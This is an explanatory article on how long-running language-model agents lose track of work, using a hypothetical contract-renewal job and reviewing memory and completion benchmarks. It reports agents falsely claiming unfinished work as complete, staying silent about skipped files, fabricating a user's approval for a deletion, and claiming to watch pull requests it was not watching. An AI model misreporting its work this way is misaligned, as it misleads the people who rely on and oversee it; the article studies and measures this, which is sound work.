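# Memory and progress tracking in long-running language-model agents: false completions, forgotten notes and repeated work

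## How a long-running agent keeps notes, and three ways it loses track

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools such as a file editor, web browser or email account and carry a job through many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) mentions large codebase migrations and long research projects as typical work, lasting from tens of minutes to several hours. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and the history of a long job soon exceeds that limit, so the agent depends on written records outside the model. If a record is wrong, or the agent fails to act on a correct one, the agent can announce unfinished work as finished, use an old price after noting the new one, or write again to someone who has already answered.

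### One job, from the first prompt to the third session

Suppose a purchasing department asks an agent to renew its contracts with 12 suppliers. A renewal is complete when the department's contract register holds a contract for the coming year, signed by both sides, at the price the supplier last quoted. The agent can read and send email, draft contracts, send them out for signature and search the register. Suppliers take days to answer, so the agent does the work in three stretches.

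The job begins when the harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the department's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In the contract job, the model first requests a search of the register, and the harness adds the 12 expiring contracts to the prompt. The model then requests an email to supplier 1, and the loop continues.

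The model itself produces only text. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, uses Claude Code as an example. Claude Code is the harness, Claude Fable 5 is the model, and nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

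The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user. At that point, according to Bolin, the work is complete from the agent's perspective. The rule doesn't require a check of the contract register, so the loop ends even if the model writes "all 12 contracts are renewed" after renewing only eight.

Every email and search result lengthens the prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, input and output combined. A few hundred tool calls may fill it. Even before then, the model's recall can become less accurate as the window fills. Anthropic calls this "context rot" and reports it in all models, though some decline more gently than others.

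So the harness has to make room. A mild method is to clear old tool results that the agent could fetch again. As Anthropic describes it to developers, this keeps the record that the call took place, so the text of supplier 3's email disappears but the fact that the agent opened it remains. Compaction goes further. The harness replaces earlier parts of the history with a summary, and the same session continues. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. The risk is that the summary leaves out something that matters later. A remark from supplier 4 that its prices are under review seems unimportant on Monday but may be decisive on Thursday. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) points out that the harness can recover compacted messages only if it has stored them somewhere else.

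The first session ends once the agent has written to all 12 suppliers. A session is a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context window, and by default, as Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* explains, it begins with no memory of the one before. (Usage varies. For Chen and colleagues a session is a period of interaction whose limits the interface sets, and in *Scaling Managed Agents* it is the permanent log of everything that happened.)

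A harness can also force such a break with a context reset, which clears the window and starts a new session from a written handoff. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic compared resets with compaction. A reset gives the model a clean slate but loses the continuity that compaction preserves, since the next session has only the information in the handoff. The comparison arose because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction alone did not fix this, but resets did. The tendency largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineer removed the resets. A finding about early stopping may therefore not apply to the next model.

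Two files carry the contract job from one session to the next. The notes file holds prices, contacts and what each supplier has said. The goal list has 12 lines, one per supplier, each marked open or done. Codex has a built-in tool for updating a plan, and Anthropic describes similar records in other settings, including a running tally kept by an agent playing Pokémon. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class such files as external memory, as opposed to internal memory, which is held in the model's weights and computational state. An investigator can open external notes, unlike internal memory, and check them against the facts.

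Some evidence suggests that a short record of current facts serves an agent better than its full history. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) tested three small open models on logs of 8 to 256 events, scoring how well they told two classes of case apart (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With the full log at 256 events, two of the models could no longer separate the classes and the third, phi-4, scored 0.68. In a further comparison at two log lengths, phi-4 scored at least 0.93 at both when it read a list of the current facts. However, that list was built by replaying the events, so it was correct. In the contract job the agent writes its own list, and unless the harness checks the entries, a mistaken one carries over to the next session with nothing to distinguish it from a true one.

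### Steps, visible text and persistence

Failures on a long job can have causes other than a context window that is too small. Chen and colleagues separate three properties, each of which can change without the others. The number of steps a job requires is a property of the task. The amount of text visible at once is a property of the model and the system serving it. Whether information persists from one session to another is a property of the whole system, including any files it keeps.

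An agent can complete a long task with a small context window. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents managed a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages with only the last 30,000 tokens of history in the model's context. A large window does not guarantee that information persists from one session to the next. If the contract agent had a million-token window but no notes, handoff or stored history, it would still open its second session without knowing that it had written to anyone. Information can also persist when every task is short, as when an assistant stores a user's preferred invoice format and applies it to a series of two-minute requests.

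Vending-Bench also provides a rough test of the small-window explanation. Its agents could keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases, but all the models, which date from early 2025 or before, had runs that went badly wrong. If filling the window were the cause, sales should have stopped around when it filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window filled. Each figure is an average of at most five very uneven runs, so the correlation is imprecise, but a full window does not explain a collapse that comes before it. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 visible tokens than with 10,000.

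Those models are old, and the task has since become harder. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending operations with a shared warehouse and paid site visits, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program. Long commercial tasks therefore remain difficult, but the agents may not have lost track of anything, since an agent with perfect records can still order the wrong goods. To distinguish losing track from making poor decisions, we need definitions that refer to particular events in a run.

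### What counts as each failure

By the third session of the contract job, most of the renewals are in order. Supplier 4 first quoted €46 a unit, then lowered its price to €42 in the second session. The agent wrote the lower price in its notes but now sends a contract at €46, and the supplier signs it. Supplier 7 has received its contract but has not signed it. Supplier 9 accepted the renewal terms by email in the second session, but the agent writes to ask whether it accepts them. The agent then marks all 12 goals done and reports the job finished.

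*Premature completion* is marking a goal, or reporting a whole task, as done when its conditions are not met, as the agent does with supplier 7. Whether a completion is premature depends on the state of the register when the agent makes the claim, regardless of what the agent had reason to expect. In *My AI agent didn't do anything*, a developer describes a real case in which an agent resumed an interrupted coding task, relied on its to-do list and declared success, although the branch that should have held its work was empty.

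Suppose instead that supplier 2 signs, the agent marks that goal done, and the supplier cancels a week later. This is not premature completion, because the mark was true when the agent made it. If the agent reports after the cancellation that all 12 contracts are in place, it makes a new, false claim. Stopping early doesn't count as premature completion by itself either. An agent that runs out of time with four goals still marked open has made no false claim about them.

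A *forgotten recorded fact* is a fact that the agent wrote down and that is still true, but that the agent does not use in a later action that needed it. Supplier 4's revised price is an example. The term applies whatever the cause. The agent may never have opened its notes, or the line with €42 may have been in its context as it drafted the contract. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for information that stops influencing an agent's decisions, even while it is still in the context window. That term also covers facts that the agent never wrote down.

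Losing a fact that was never written down resembles forgetting a note, but it is a different failure. If supplier 11 mentions a new delivery address in an email, the agent reads it without making a note, and compaction then removes the email, the contract may go out with the old address. A better way of consulting the notes would not help, because the agent never recorded the new address. Unread notes alone don't establish a forgotten-note failure either. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never retrieved one. An investigator would still have to find a later action that needed something in those summaries, and Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may itself have helped the model reason.

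*Needless repetition* is repeating a finished interaction when nothing has changed to justify it, as with the second request to supplier 9. In another example, from Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods did arrive, but the agent emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

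If supplier 6 has not replied for a week, sending it a reminder does not count as repeated work, even if the wording is identical to the first email, because that interaction is unfinished. Counting duplicate actions would miss this difference. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied a failure taxonomy from UC Berkeley to the runs of investigation agents and found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs of one model, Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 59% of its failed ones. Some of that repetition was probably ordinary exploration.

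### Why the three belong together

An agent on a long job needs agreement among the state of the world, its own record of that state, and what it does. In the third session of the contract job that agreement has broken down at different points:

| | The world | The agent's record | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature completion (supplier 7) | Contract unsigned | Goal marked done | Reports the job finished |
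| Forgotten recorded fact (supplier 4) | Price is €42 | Notes give €42 | Contracts at €46 |
| Needless repetition (supplier 9) | Terms accepted | Notes show no reply yet | Asks again |

The agent follows a false record for supplier 7 and acts against a true one for supplier 4. An agent may repeat a request, as in the third row, either because it failed to note the answer or despite having noted it. No single source of evidence is therefore enough to find all three errors. Someone reading only the notes would miss the error with supplier 4, and someone reading only the goal list would miss the one with supplier 7. The log of sent emails shows two requests each to suppliers 6 and 9, but only the replies show which second request was unnecessary.

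Asking the agent what it thinks the current state is may not be a reliable shortcut. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two small models a task of moving files whose locks kept changing. Each announcement named the file but didn't say whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, one of the models tended to answer questions about the locks with the outdated value. The models' answers about the locks were in general a limited guide to what they did. Reasoning just before each action prevented most of the forbidden moves that reasoning could prevent, and an accurate table of the locks did not reproduce the benefit. This seems at odds with the good results from lists of current facts in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, though the tasks differ, and both studies used models far smaller than those in commercial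 agents. *Beyond Memory* (2026) likewise found that having an agent state its beliefs about a task was not enough for reliable decisions. Its method keeps checking those beliefs for consistency.

The failures can also cause one another. The agent forgets supplier 4's latest quoted price, which the goal required, so marking that renewal done at €46 is a second premature completion. Only ten of the 12 renewals meet their conditions. A remedy for one failure can also increase another. After the empty-branch incident, the developer in *My AI agent didn't do anything* instructed the agent to compare its to-do list with the branch whenever it resumed. Had that rule been in force, the agent would have started over and repeated some work, which the developer was glad to accept. A purchasing department might not accept it if starting over meant writing to all 12 suppliers again.

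## Choosing a test: questions about the past, or tasks that depend on it

Researchers test an agent's memory in two main ways. They give it a long history and ask questions about what happened, or they give it a task that it can complete only by acting on something from earlier. In the contract job, a tester could ask which price supplier 4 last quoted, or could tell the agent to send supplier 4 its contract and then check the price the agent put in it. An agent that has €42 in its notes might answer the question correctly and still send the contract at €46, a mistake that only the task would expose.

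A high score on questions about the past shows that the system kept the facts, found them on request and passed them to the model in a usable form. It does not show that the agent would have looked for them unprompted, because the question specifies what to look for. In most such tests, the history is a finished record that someone else produced, so the agent never has to decide what to write down, never reports work as finished and has no opportunity to repeat any.

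A high score on tasks is better evidence than correct answers about the past that memory guides what an agent does, as long as the agent could not have succeeded without it. If supplier 4 had never changed its price, a correct contract would be little evidence of memory. A low score is harder to interpret, since the agent may have remembered everything but misread a screen or planned badly. A high score can also hide mistakes, because a register with 12 correct contracts looks the same whether the agent wrote to supplier 9 once or five times.

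### Questions about a stored history

Developers of most published memory systems report scores on one of two question sets, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evaluations of 52 systems released since 2023, and these two sets made up 62% of the benchmark uses it counted. Developers reported no results on tasks that an agent carries out for any of the 52, but the count excludes systems tested only on such tasks.

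LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, contains ten long conversations, each between two people and spread over as many as 35 sessions. Huang and colleagues used 1,986 questions about them. Some questions concern a single session, and others combine several. Others ask about dates and order, draw on general knowledge, or have no answer in the conversation, in which case the model should decline to answer. No question type covers facts that later changed.

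LongMemEval, also from 2024, does include such questions. Its 500 questions are about chat histories between a user and an assistant, which range from 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens. One type of question asks for the current value of something that changed between sessions, as a question about Supplier 4's price would.

MemoryAgentBench (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) gives an agent a long text in chunks, followed by questions after the last chunk. Its four parts test whether the agent can find particular facts, combine information from the whole text, learn to classify new inputs from labeled examples, and choose the newer of two conflicting statements. The first part reuses LongMemEval material, joined into five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens each.

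Length matters because a model can pass a short test by rereading the whole history. A LoCoMo history averages about 16,000 tokens. When Huang and colleagues put the full conversation in the prompt of the open model Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.669 out of 1, while the best memory system scored 0.683. On the 355,000-token dialogues, which exceed that model's context window, the same approach scored 0.190 and the best memory system 0.627. A good LoCoMo score from a model with a large context window is therefore weak evidence that its external notes work.

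In *LongMemEval-V2* (May 2026), Wu, Ji and colleagues replaced the chats with records of agents at work. They collected 1,540 runs in which web agents used a shopping site, its administration pages, a forum and the business platform ServiceNow. About half the runs succeeded. The memory system takes in 100 runs, or about 25 million tokens, in the smaller version of the test and about 500 runs, or 115 million tokens, in the larger one. The answer to a question lies in 1.4 runs on average and in five at most.

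The 451 questions, all written by hand, cover five abilities:

- *Static state recall:* what the pages look like and what their controls do.
- *Dynamic state tracking:* how the environment changes after an action.
- *Workflow knowledge:* the steps of a common task.
- *Environment gotchas:* recurring problems peculiar to this environment.
- *Premise awareness:* noticing that a question assumes something false here.

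In the contract job, questions like these would mostly be about how the register works, not how far along the renewals are. The older LongMemEval may be a better test of whether an agent keeps up with changing prices.

The procedure isolates the memory system by using the same model to answer every question. The memory system receives the runs one after another, then a question, and returns evidence, which the researchers cut off at 200,000 tokens. The model reads that evidence and answers. The questions are hard to answer by guessing. Without any history, the best frontier model that Wu and colleagues tried answered 14.1% correctly.

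The best reported result, 72.5%, comes from the paper's own system, AgentRunbook-C, which stores the runs as files and has a coding agent search them with the help of instructions and scripts. Codex without these additions reached 69.3%. The more usual approach is to retrieve stored passages that match the question, and the strongest existing system of that kind reached 48.5%. The 3.2-point difference between AgentRunbook-C and plain Codex amounts to about 14 questions, so most of the gain over passage retrieval seems to come from letting an agent search files at all. These searches are slow: Codex took about three minutes per question, which would be hard to accept before each of several hundred actions.

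A pilot study suggests that agents can have difficulty applying past experience even when they don't have to search for it. Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, received only the runs that contained the answers. It answered 98.6% of the static recall questions correctly, but only 51.7% of the gotcha questions. In a gotcha question, the model gets a message and screenshot from an inexperienced worker and has to recognize which past problem applies.

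### Tasks that depend on memory

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether agents apply stored facts that nobody asks about directly. The agent receives a vague request, such as to book "that flight", and must produce a complete tool call using details from earlier conversations.

The researchers mixed conversations involving tools with unrelated chat, and a language model extracted facts from the resulting 2,029 sessions, put them in order and removed contradictions. To make each task, they chose a tool call that depended on those facts, then had a model write a request for it that left out the values. They discarded the task if a second model could reconstruct the call from only the request and the tool's documentation. This left 400 tasks. In a sample of 200, expert reviewers judged that 91.3% required the history, so roughly one task in 11 may not.

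The researchers tested seven memory systems, each with three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. The main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the agent supplies wrong values or omits required ones. In the main comparison, the researchers told the agent which tool to use, so the score reflects only the values. With the largest model, the best system, A-Mem, scored 35.9 and the weakest scored 22.4.

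A further experiment varied which memories the model could see. The model scored 10.0 with none, 30.7 with the best ordinary retrieval and 53.8 when the researchers supplied exactly the right ones. Shen and colleagues conclude from the 23-point gap between the last two scores that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But even with the right memories, the model fell 46 points short of a perfect score, twice that gap. Some of this shortfall came from errors other than ignoring facts. When a value never appeared in the history and the tool's default was correct, the models often invented something plausible. They also corrupted long strings such as addresses. Still, when the researchers sorted the errors by cause, the stronger memory systems had a larger share of errors in which the system had retrieved a fact but the model had not used it.

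F1 gives partial credit, but a contract with the right supplier and dates is still wrong if the price is wrong. In a test of tool choice, the whole call was correct in only 18.25% of cases, even with no competing tools available. Newer models would probably do better, but the design would still be limited because each task ends with a single proposed call. The call has no effect, so the agent cannot repeat an interaction or claim that a long job is done.

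Games allow longer tests. *FlashAdventure* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on playing 34 browser games from beginning to end, including detective stories, escape rooms and simulations. The agent sees only the screen, acts by mouse and keyboard, and can take at most 1,000 actions. A player often has to pick up an object or question a suspect long before the result is useful. This delay, which the researchers call the observation-behavior gap, averaged 251 steps in human play.

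People finished 97% of the games with unlimited steps but only 51% within 1,000 steps, so 51% is the fairer comparison for an agent. The agents, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, did far worse. The most successful agent finished two games, both from the same hidden-object series.

Ahn and colleagues also built an agent called COAST, which explores and records clues in a file, matches them with situations it has seen to propose things to try, and then tries them. It also keeps a list of resolved goals so that it does not attempt them again. A false entry on that list would stop it from returning to unfinished work. COAST finished two more games than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did without it, and its share of milestones rose by at most 2.78 percentage points. On a sample of five games, the agent reached 42.4% of the milestones when it only collected clues, 57.9% when it could also try to solve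 problems, and 65.6% with the matching step added. Five games are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern fits the Mem2ActBench result that having the right fact is not enough.

The low scores alone do not show how much of the failure was due to memory. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct subtasks as hints, it reached every milestone in one Sherlock Holmes game in 758 steps. Without the hints, it had reached only one milestone in 1,000 steps. In an office escape game, it failed to reach the first milestone even with hints, because it could not work out the visual patterns.

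Ahn and colleagues used a second agent as a judge to score the games without human labor. The judge has a list of milestones for each game. It takes over where the player stopped and looks for evidence in the game, for example by opening a notebook to see how many suspects the player has found. For most games it checks the milestones in order and stops at the first one the player has not reached. In 300 sampled runs it agreed with human judges 94% of the time, though it had more trouble when it needed to count several items at once. Like an end-state check, it relies on the state of the game rather than on the player's reports, but the judge is a model and can misread the screen.

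### The same memory systems on both kinds of test

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested 11 memory substrates in both ways. A memory substrate is the form in which a system stores past experience, plus its methods for writing, reading and maintaining it. The simplest substrates keep the raw text and search it by keyword or by meaning. Others write short summaries, linked notes, a tree of summaries, or a graph of entities and their relations. Two turn earlier attempts into reusable advice. The remaining three train facts into the model's weights, put the full history in the prompt, or reload selected episodes. The researchers used three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 26B, and changed only the substrate within each model's tests.

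Two of the four benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, consist of questions, and the other two, ALFWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard, consist of tasks. ALFWorld has 134 tasks in a simulated household, such as moving an object somewhere else, and the agent can draw on records of 100 successful and 100 failed runs. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 programming problems, and the agent can consult solutions and failed attempts from other problems.

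The study lists eight demands that a test can place on memory. Four of them are especially relevant to a long job. *Updating* means using a newer value in place of an old one. *Consolidating* means combining information spread over a long history. *Forgetting* means removing or suppressing stored material. *Learning from past failures* means using the record of an unsuccessful attempt to avoid another. The benchmarks cover these unevenly:

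| Benchmark | Updating | Consolidating | Forgetting | Learning from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | No | Partly | No | No |
| MemoryAgentBench: finding facts | Yes | Partly | Indirectly | No |
| MemoryAgentBench: understanding the whole text | No | Yes | No | No |
| MemoryAgentBench: learning from examples | No | Partly | No | No |
| MemoryAgentBench: resolving conflicts | Yes | No | Indirectly | No |
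| ALFWorld | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

"Indirectly" means that the answer must leave out an outdated fact, though the fact may stay in storage. None of the four benchmarks includes an instruction to delete something. They also don't test whether an agent can revise its notes as a project changes, find and correct its own earlier errors, or do work in later sessions that depends on what it wrote in earlier ones. An agent that maintains a notes file and a goal list has to do all of these.

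Huang and colleagues did test one benchmark with dependent sessions, MemoryArena, in a supplement that used only Qwen3-8B. The agent solved nine of 40 mathematics tasks with the full history in its prompt, eight with linked notes and six with MemoryArena's own keyword search. On 270 travel-planning tasks, every substrate earned between 2.6% and 4.0% of the available partial credit. These scores are too low to rank the substrates, and the model may have been too weak for the tasks.

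In the main comparison, no substrate was best everywhere, and a good score on questions did not guarantee a good score on tasks. The entity graph led on LoCoMo with all three models but never led on ALFWorld:

| Model | LoCoMo score, entity graph | ALFWorld tasks completed, entity graph | ALFWorld tasks completed, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.648 | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.683 | 23.1% | 22.4% |
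| Gemma 4 26B | 0.719 | 4.5% | 7.5% |

With two of the models, the graph did come first on the programming problems, where an old solution can serve as part of a new one. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B did best with strategies distilled from earlier runs, completing 32.1% of tasks compared with 21.6% for keyword search. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but distilled strategies did not come first with either of the other models. One ALFWorld task changes the score by 0.75 percentage points, so small differences between substrates deserve little weight.

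Retrieving more stored items also had opposite effects on the two benchmarks. On LoCoMo, all four substrates in this experiment did better with 20 items than with one. On ALFWorld, four out of five did worse with five items than with one, and the distilled strategies lost about seven points. Huang and colleagues suggest that retrieved text draws the model's attention away from its current situation. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they observed a small shift of this kind on ALFWorld in Qwen3-8B, while the fall in success was in Qwen3-32B. Whatever the cause, a developer who sets the number of retrieved notes by testing on questions may set it too high for an agent that has to act.

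A memory score can rise because the model has lost information. On the questions about conflicting facts, Qwen3-32B with the full history in its prompt improved from 0.27 to 0.48 as the history grew from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. The longer history no longer fitted, so the harness dropped the oldest part, including many outdated facts, which left the model with fewer old values to confuse with new ones. In the contract job, the same loss would also erase every price that a supplier had quoted early and never changed.

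### Matching the test to the failure

A tester who suspects that an agent forgets recorded facts can test the same fact both ways. In one copy of the contract job, the tester asks for supplier 4's latest price. In another, the agent drafts the contract. A correct answer and a wrong price in the contract suggest that the agent can find the price but does not use it. If both are wrong, the price may be missing from the notes, or the agent may be unable to find it. The tester needs separate copies because the question would remind the agent of the price.

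For the other two failures, questions about the past are of little help:

| Failure | Test that can reveal it | What the tester compares | Would a question about the past reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature completion (supplier 7) | A task in which the agent itself decides when the work is done | The agent's claim or goal list with the state of the register | No. The agent may repeat its own false record |
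| Forgotten recorded fact (supplier 4) | A task whose correct action needs an earlier fact, as in Mem2ActBench | The notes with the action | Only if the agent cannot find the fact |
| Needless repetition (supplier 9) | A long task with a full log of actions and replies, as in FlashAdventure | The second interaction with the outcome of the first and anything that changed since | No. The agent may know the answer and ask again |

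The standard benchmarks hardly test for needless repetition. The question sets contain no interactions to repeat. Ahn and colleagues saw agents return to the same places and repeat identical actions, but a repeat lowers a FlashAdventure score only by using up steps. Premature completion gets little direct attention either, and in FlashAdventure the agent can see whether it has finished the game. But testers can detect premature completion in any task with an end-state check by comparing the result with the agent's own claim. Repetition may leave no evidence in the final state. If supplier 9 signs after receiving the same request twice, the register holds one valid contract, and the duplicate request appears only in the emails.

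## Checking whether a goal marked complete is complete

To check an agent's completion claims, the tester writes down before the run what each goal requires. The tester then turns those conditions into end-state checks, which are programs that inspect the environment, in this case the contract register, rather than the agent's report. The tester records each time the agent marks a goal done and compares that mark with the result of the check, both at that moment and at the end of the run.

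### From conditions to checks

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion for completion. "Renew supplier 4" has no such criterion until someone decides what counts as renewed. In the contract job, a contract counts as renewed if it meets the three conditions set at the start: the right year, both signatures and the last quoted price. The tester should fix these conditions before the run, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the agent produced.

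Complex goals may need many more conditions. In the March 2026 experiments at Anthropic, one agent wrote software and another tested it, and the two had to agree on what "done" meant before coding began. They set 27 conditions for one stage of a program for making video games.

The whole job needs its own completion condition. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OneDayAgent* that completing every subtask does not guarantee that the result satisfies the original request. If the contract agent's first search returned only 11 of the 12 expiring contracts, its goal list would have 11 lines. The agent could mark every line correctly and still wrongly report that all the contracts are renewed.

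A check should also use a source that the agent cannot alter. The register is suitable because the contract agent can search it but cannot edit it. The agent's quotation of an approval is not enough, because the agent may have made it up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. If each renewal needed a manager's approval, the check would have to use the manager's own messages.

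Before the run, the tester should try the check on one correct contract and on several with one defect each, such as a missing signature, an old price or the wrong year. The check should accept the correct contract and reject the rest.

The log records each goal the agent marks complete as an edit to the goal list, and the agent's claim about the whole job is in its last message. The harness can run the check after every edit and save the result with the time. It must not show the result to the agent, because the agent could then correct itself, and the tester would be measuring a different harness, one that gives the agent feedback.

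Checking only at the end can miss premature completion marks and make correct ones look false. If supplier 7 signs an hour after the agent marks its renewal done, the final register holds a valid contract and the premature mark goes unnoticed. If a supplier cancels after signing, a mark that was correct when the agent made it looks false.

An end-state check cannot detect false claims about what the agent did. Suppose the agent writes that it confirmed every signature in the register, but the log contains no such search. The claim is false even if every supplier has signed. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists, among that model's failures, a case in which it said it was looking after pull requests (proposed code changes) when it was not. The tester has to compare such claims with the log to catch them.

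### Two error rates

Suppose that in another run of the contract job, the agent marks 11 of the 12 renewals done and reports the whole job finished. The register shows nine renewals that meet all the conditions, and all nine are among the 11. Of the other three, supplier 7 has not signed, supplier 4 has signed at the old price, and the agent has left supplier 12's renewal open. No contract changed between when the agent marked it done and the end of the run.

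| | Conditions met | Conditions not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked done | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Left open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Two of the 11 marks (18%) are false. Someone who wants to rely on a particular entry can use this figure to estimate how likely a contract marked done is to be unfinished.

Two of the three unfinished contracts (67%) are marked complete. This percentage measures how much of the unfinished work is missing from the list's open goals. A manager who followed up only on the open goals would contact supplier 12 and miss the other two.

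The first figure can improve just because the agent finishes more of the work. If the job had 100 contracts and the same three were unfinished, 2 of 99 completion marks would be false, or 2%, but the second figure would still be 67%. The second figure is a better measure of how the agent reports unfinished work, though it is very imprecise with only three such contracts.

The agent's final report is another false claim, and it contradicts the agent's own list, where supplier 12 is still open. False reports should be counted separately because an agent may keep an accurate list and then write a false summary.

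The table also covers finished goals that the agent left open. There are none here, but this error can be common. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that navigate an environment and interact with objects in it. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. In the contract job, an agent that failed to mark a signed renewal as complete might well write to the supplier again.

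### How often agents report unfinished work as finished

Most published figures resemble the second rate. Researchers start with failed or incomplete runs and count how many the agent presented as successful.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compared the final state of the environment with the correct one and found that 1,730 runs had failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action, such as a refund. In 44%, it said that it could not finish, handed the customer to a person or asked whether to proceed. The remaining 20% were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and human labels agreed with this classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

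The answer to the first question is very different. The same data include 616 false claims of success and 8,146 successful runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false.

The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It was between 45% and 48% in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. Advani suggests that independent verification may discourage false claims, but telecom is a single domain with 15 cases, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

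Advani also examined AppWorld, in which agents carry out tasks in personal apps and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop, so nobody has to interpret a closing message. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% said "success". That figure excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without an entry and two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. The models, which included GPT-4o, were also old. Even so, false claims made up a larger share of failures on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%), which may be a reason to check easy tasks as well as difficult ones.

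The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent has to review a set of files and report how it scoped the review. Two of the five scenarios use documents (a software team's backlog and a collection of mathematical proofs), and the other three are a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them.

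They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it reached the agent's context. By this lenient measure, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% explicitly claimed a full review, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. A selection of the models shows how much they differed:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Of these, explicitly claimed a full review | Of these, did not mention the gap |
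|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% |

Grok-4.6 looks by far the most honest if only explicit claims of completion count, but if silence about unfinished work also counts, it misled the reader in about 76% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. Premature completion as defined here requires a claim, so the figure for explicit claims is the closer measure of it, but a purchasing manager would want to know both.

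Runs that skipped files missed more of the defects the researchers had planted. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs whose reports disclosed a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Getting agents to do more of the work did not make their reports much more reliable. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents. More runs then covered every file, but among the runs that still missed files, between 83% and 100% did not disclose the omission, depending on the model.

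These rates do not apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions from real use, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. That figure is a share of the problems found, so it does not measure how often a claim of completion is false.

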